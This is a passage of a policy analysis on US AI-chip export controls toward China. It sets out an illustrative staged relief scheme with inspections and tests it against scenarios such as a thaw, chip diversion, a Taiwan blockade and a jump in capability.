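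If the United States permanently refuses to sell chips to China, it never has to recover them. A permanent refusal is also easy to enforce and leaves nothing for lobbyists to negotiate. But a lead in AI helps safety only if those ahead use the extra time to work on safety. The refusal also gives Beijing no reason to admit inspectors, and China's own chip factories will matter more each year. If the United States wants any limits on Chinese AI, it will have to offer something in return, though that could be limits on American AI instead of chips.

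Others think the controls get in the way of safety. In *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race* (2025), Alvin Graylin and Paul Triolo argued that the controls had deepened mistrust and sped up a race that endangers everyone, and called for cooperation instead. Events since then give this argument limited support, since the two governments set up their AI incident channel while the controls were in force. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that joint action is very difficult because each values AI for global competition. That competition would continue without the controls. Still, talking about incidents is much easier than opening a laboratory to inspectors, and nobody has tested whether Beijing would accept inspections in return for relief from the controls.

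### An illustrative design

The design below is an illustration, and no government or researcher has proposed it in this form. It combines the early, easily reversed relief that worked in Libya and Vietnam, the UAE rule's expiry date, O'Keefe's safety commitments and the Iran deal's 30-day clock. The quantities are invented, though quarterly sales at about this level would have spread the H200 allowance over three years.

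| Stage | What Chinese companies may get | Limit, in H100-equivalents | What China must do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rented chips in third countries | 50,000 in total | Declare its large data centres and pass two quarterly inspections in a row |
| 2 | Sold chips | 70,000 a quarter | Pass four more in a row |
| 3 | Older chipmaking tools | A fixed list of machines | Pass eight more in a row, after the United States, the Netherlands and Japan agree how to restore their controls |

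China would pass an inspection only if inspectors found at least 97% of the chips where they should be, with no more than 3,000 missing in total. China would also keep the chips away from its armed forces. Both China and American laboratories would test their most capable models before release and share the results.

Each relaxation suspends the national control for 12 months and lapses unless Washington renews it. If inspectors raise an alarm, deliveries to the buyer stop that day, and an independent panel has 30 days to review the evidence. The national control returns if the panel confirms a serious breach, or if China keeps the panel's inspectors out. The president can stop everything sooner in an emergency, but the United States then refunds advance payments and pays a penalty unless the panel finds a breach.

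### A lasting thaw

If relations stay good and China keeps its promises and passes 90% of its inspections, the earlier formula for consecutive good quarters gives a wait of about 2.3 quarters for the first stage, another 5.2 for the second and another 13.2 for the third. Renting would start after about seven months, sales after nearly two years and tools after a little over five years.

Washington would have to renew the suspension at least four times before then, and at least one presidential election would fall in that period. Sales of 280,000 a year would equal about a third of Huawei's expected output for 2026, which seems enough to interest Beijing.

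The limits have to shrink as software improves. If software improves threefold a year, the sender would have to cut the 50,000 rented chips to about 17,000 after one year. It would be hard to justify shrinking the reward of a country that had kept every promise.

China would have bought about 910,000 H100-equivalents by the time tools became available, and about 780,000 would still work if 9% failed each year. If the thaw ended after that, the design would not recover those chips or any tools already installed.

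### Slow, hidden diversion

Suppose that, after sales begin, a buyer sends 2% of each quarterly lot, or 1,400 chips, to a military institute. Inspectors find the other 98% every quarter, so the buyer always passes the percentage test. But the missing chips total 4,200 in the third quarter, which triggers the limit on missing chips and stops deliveries to the buyer after about nine months. The panel takes up to another month to confirm the case. Because the chips went to a military institute, one confirmed case is enough to bring back the national control.

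Ten months is much shorter than the 23 that passed in the Megaspeed case, but by then the diverted chips would have performed about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, one and a half times what it took to train GPT-4. If dummy servers fooled half of the inspections, discovery would take three months longer on average. An engineer who reported the diversion might end it before an inspection did.

The design stops the next lot and closes the rented accounts, but it doesn't recover the 4,200 chips or anything the institute trained on them. Other buyers, who may have done nothing wrong, keep about 206,000 chips but lose their further supply because of what someone else did.

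### A crisis over Taiwan

If China blockaded Taiwan a year after sales began, the president would use the emergency power, and operators would close the rented accounts within a day. Chips still in the warehouse would stay there. Beijing would know the date of the blockade in advance, but the quarterly lots would prevent it from collecting more than one lot early.

The 280,000 chips already in China keep running. In 90 days, at 40% of full speed, they could perform about 8.7 × 10²⁶ operations, more than 1.5 times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4.

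Those chips would also keep their relative value for longer than usual, because the blockade would cut off most of Nvidia's production. If American developers' computing power grew by only 20% a year instead of fourfold, China's existing stock, measured relative to theirs, would fall to 76% of its former level after a year instead of 23%. Huawei could keep making chips on the mainland.

The penalty looks absurd here, since the United States would owe money to a country that was blockading Taiwan, its main chip supplier. An exception for the use of force would fix that, if both governments could agree on a definition that didn't cover every naval exercise. The threat of losing 70,000 chips a quarter would also be unlikely to deter a government prepared to risk war over Taiwan.

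### A jump in capability while relations are good

In the last situation, everyone keeps their commitments. A year after sales begin, researchers find a training method that does ten times as much with the same chips, and tests show the resulting models can do something dangerous. Inspectors still find the chips in the right places, so the design as written triggers no change until the next renewal, which could be almost 12 months away.

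It therefore needs another trigger, which would let either government call a review when a model crossed an agreed danger level in testing. The next lot of chips and any new rentals would stop for, say, 60 days while both countries repeated the tests. China would reasonably ask what American developers had to stop during that time. A pause by American companies is possible, since Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both announced slowdowns in September 2026, but ABC News reports that Trump played down the need for one.

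Stopping the supply would achieve little anyway. The 280,000 chips already sold would do the work of 2.8 million, equal to ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power available to China at the end of 2025. Washington could switch off the rented chips in a day, but it couldn't take back the new method or the models trained with it. Reducing the danger would require each country to hold back particular training runs and let the other check that it had, but the methods for checking what a chip is training are still research prototypes.
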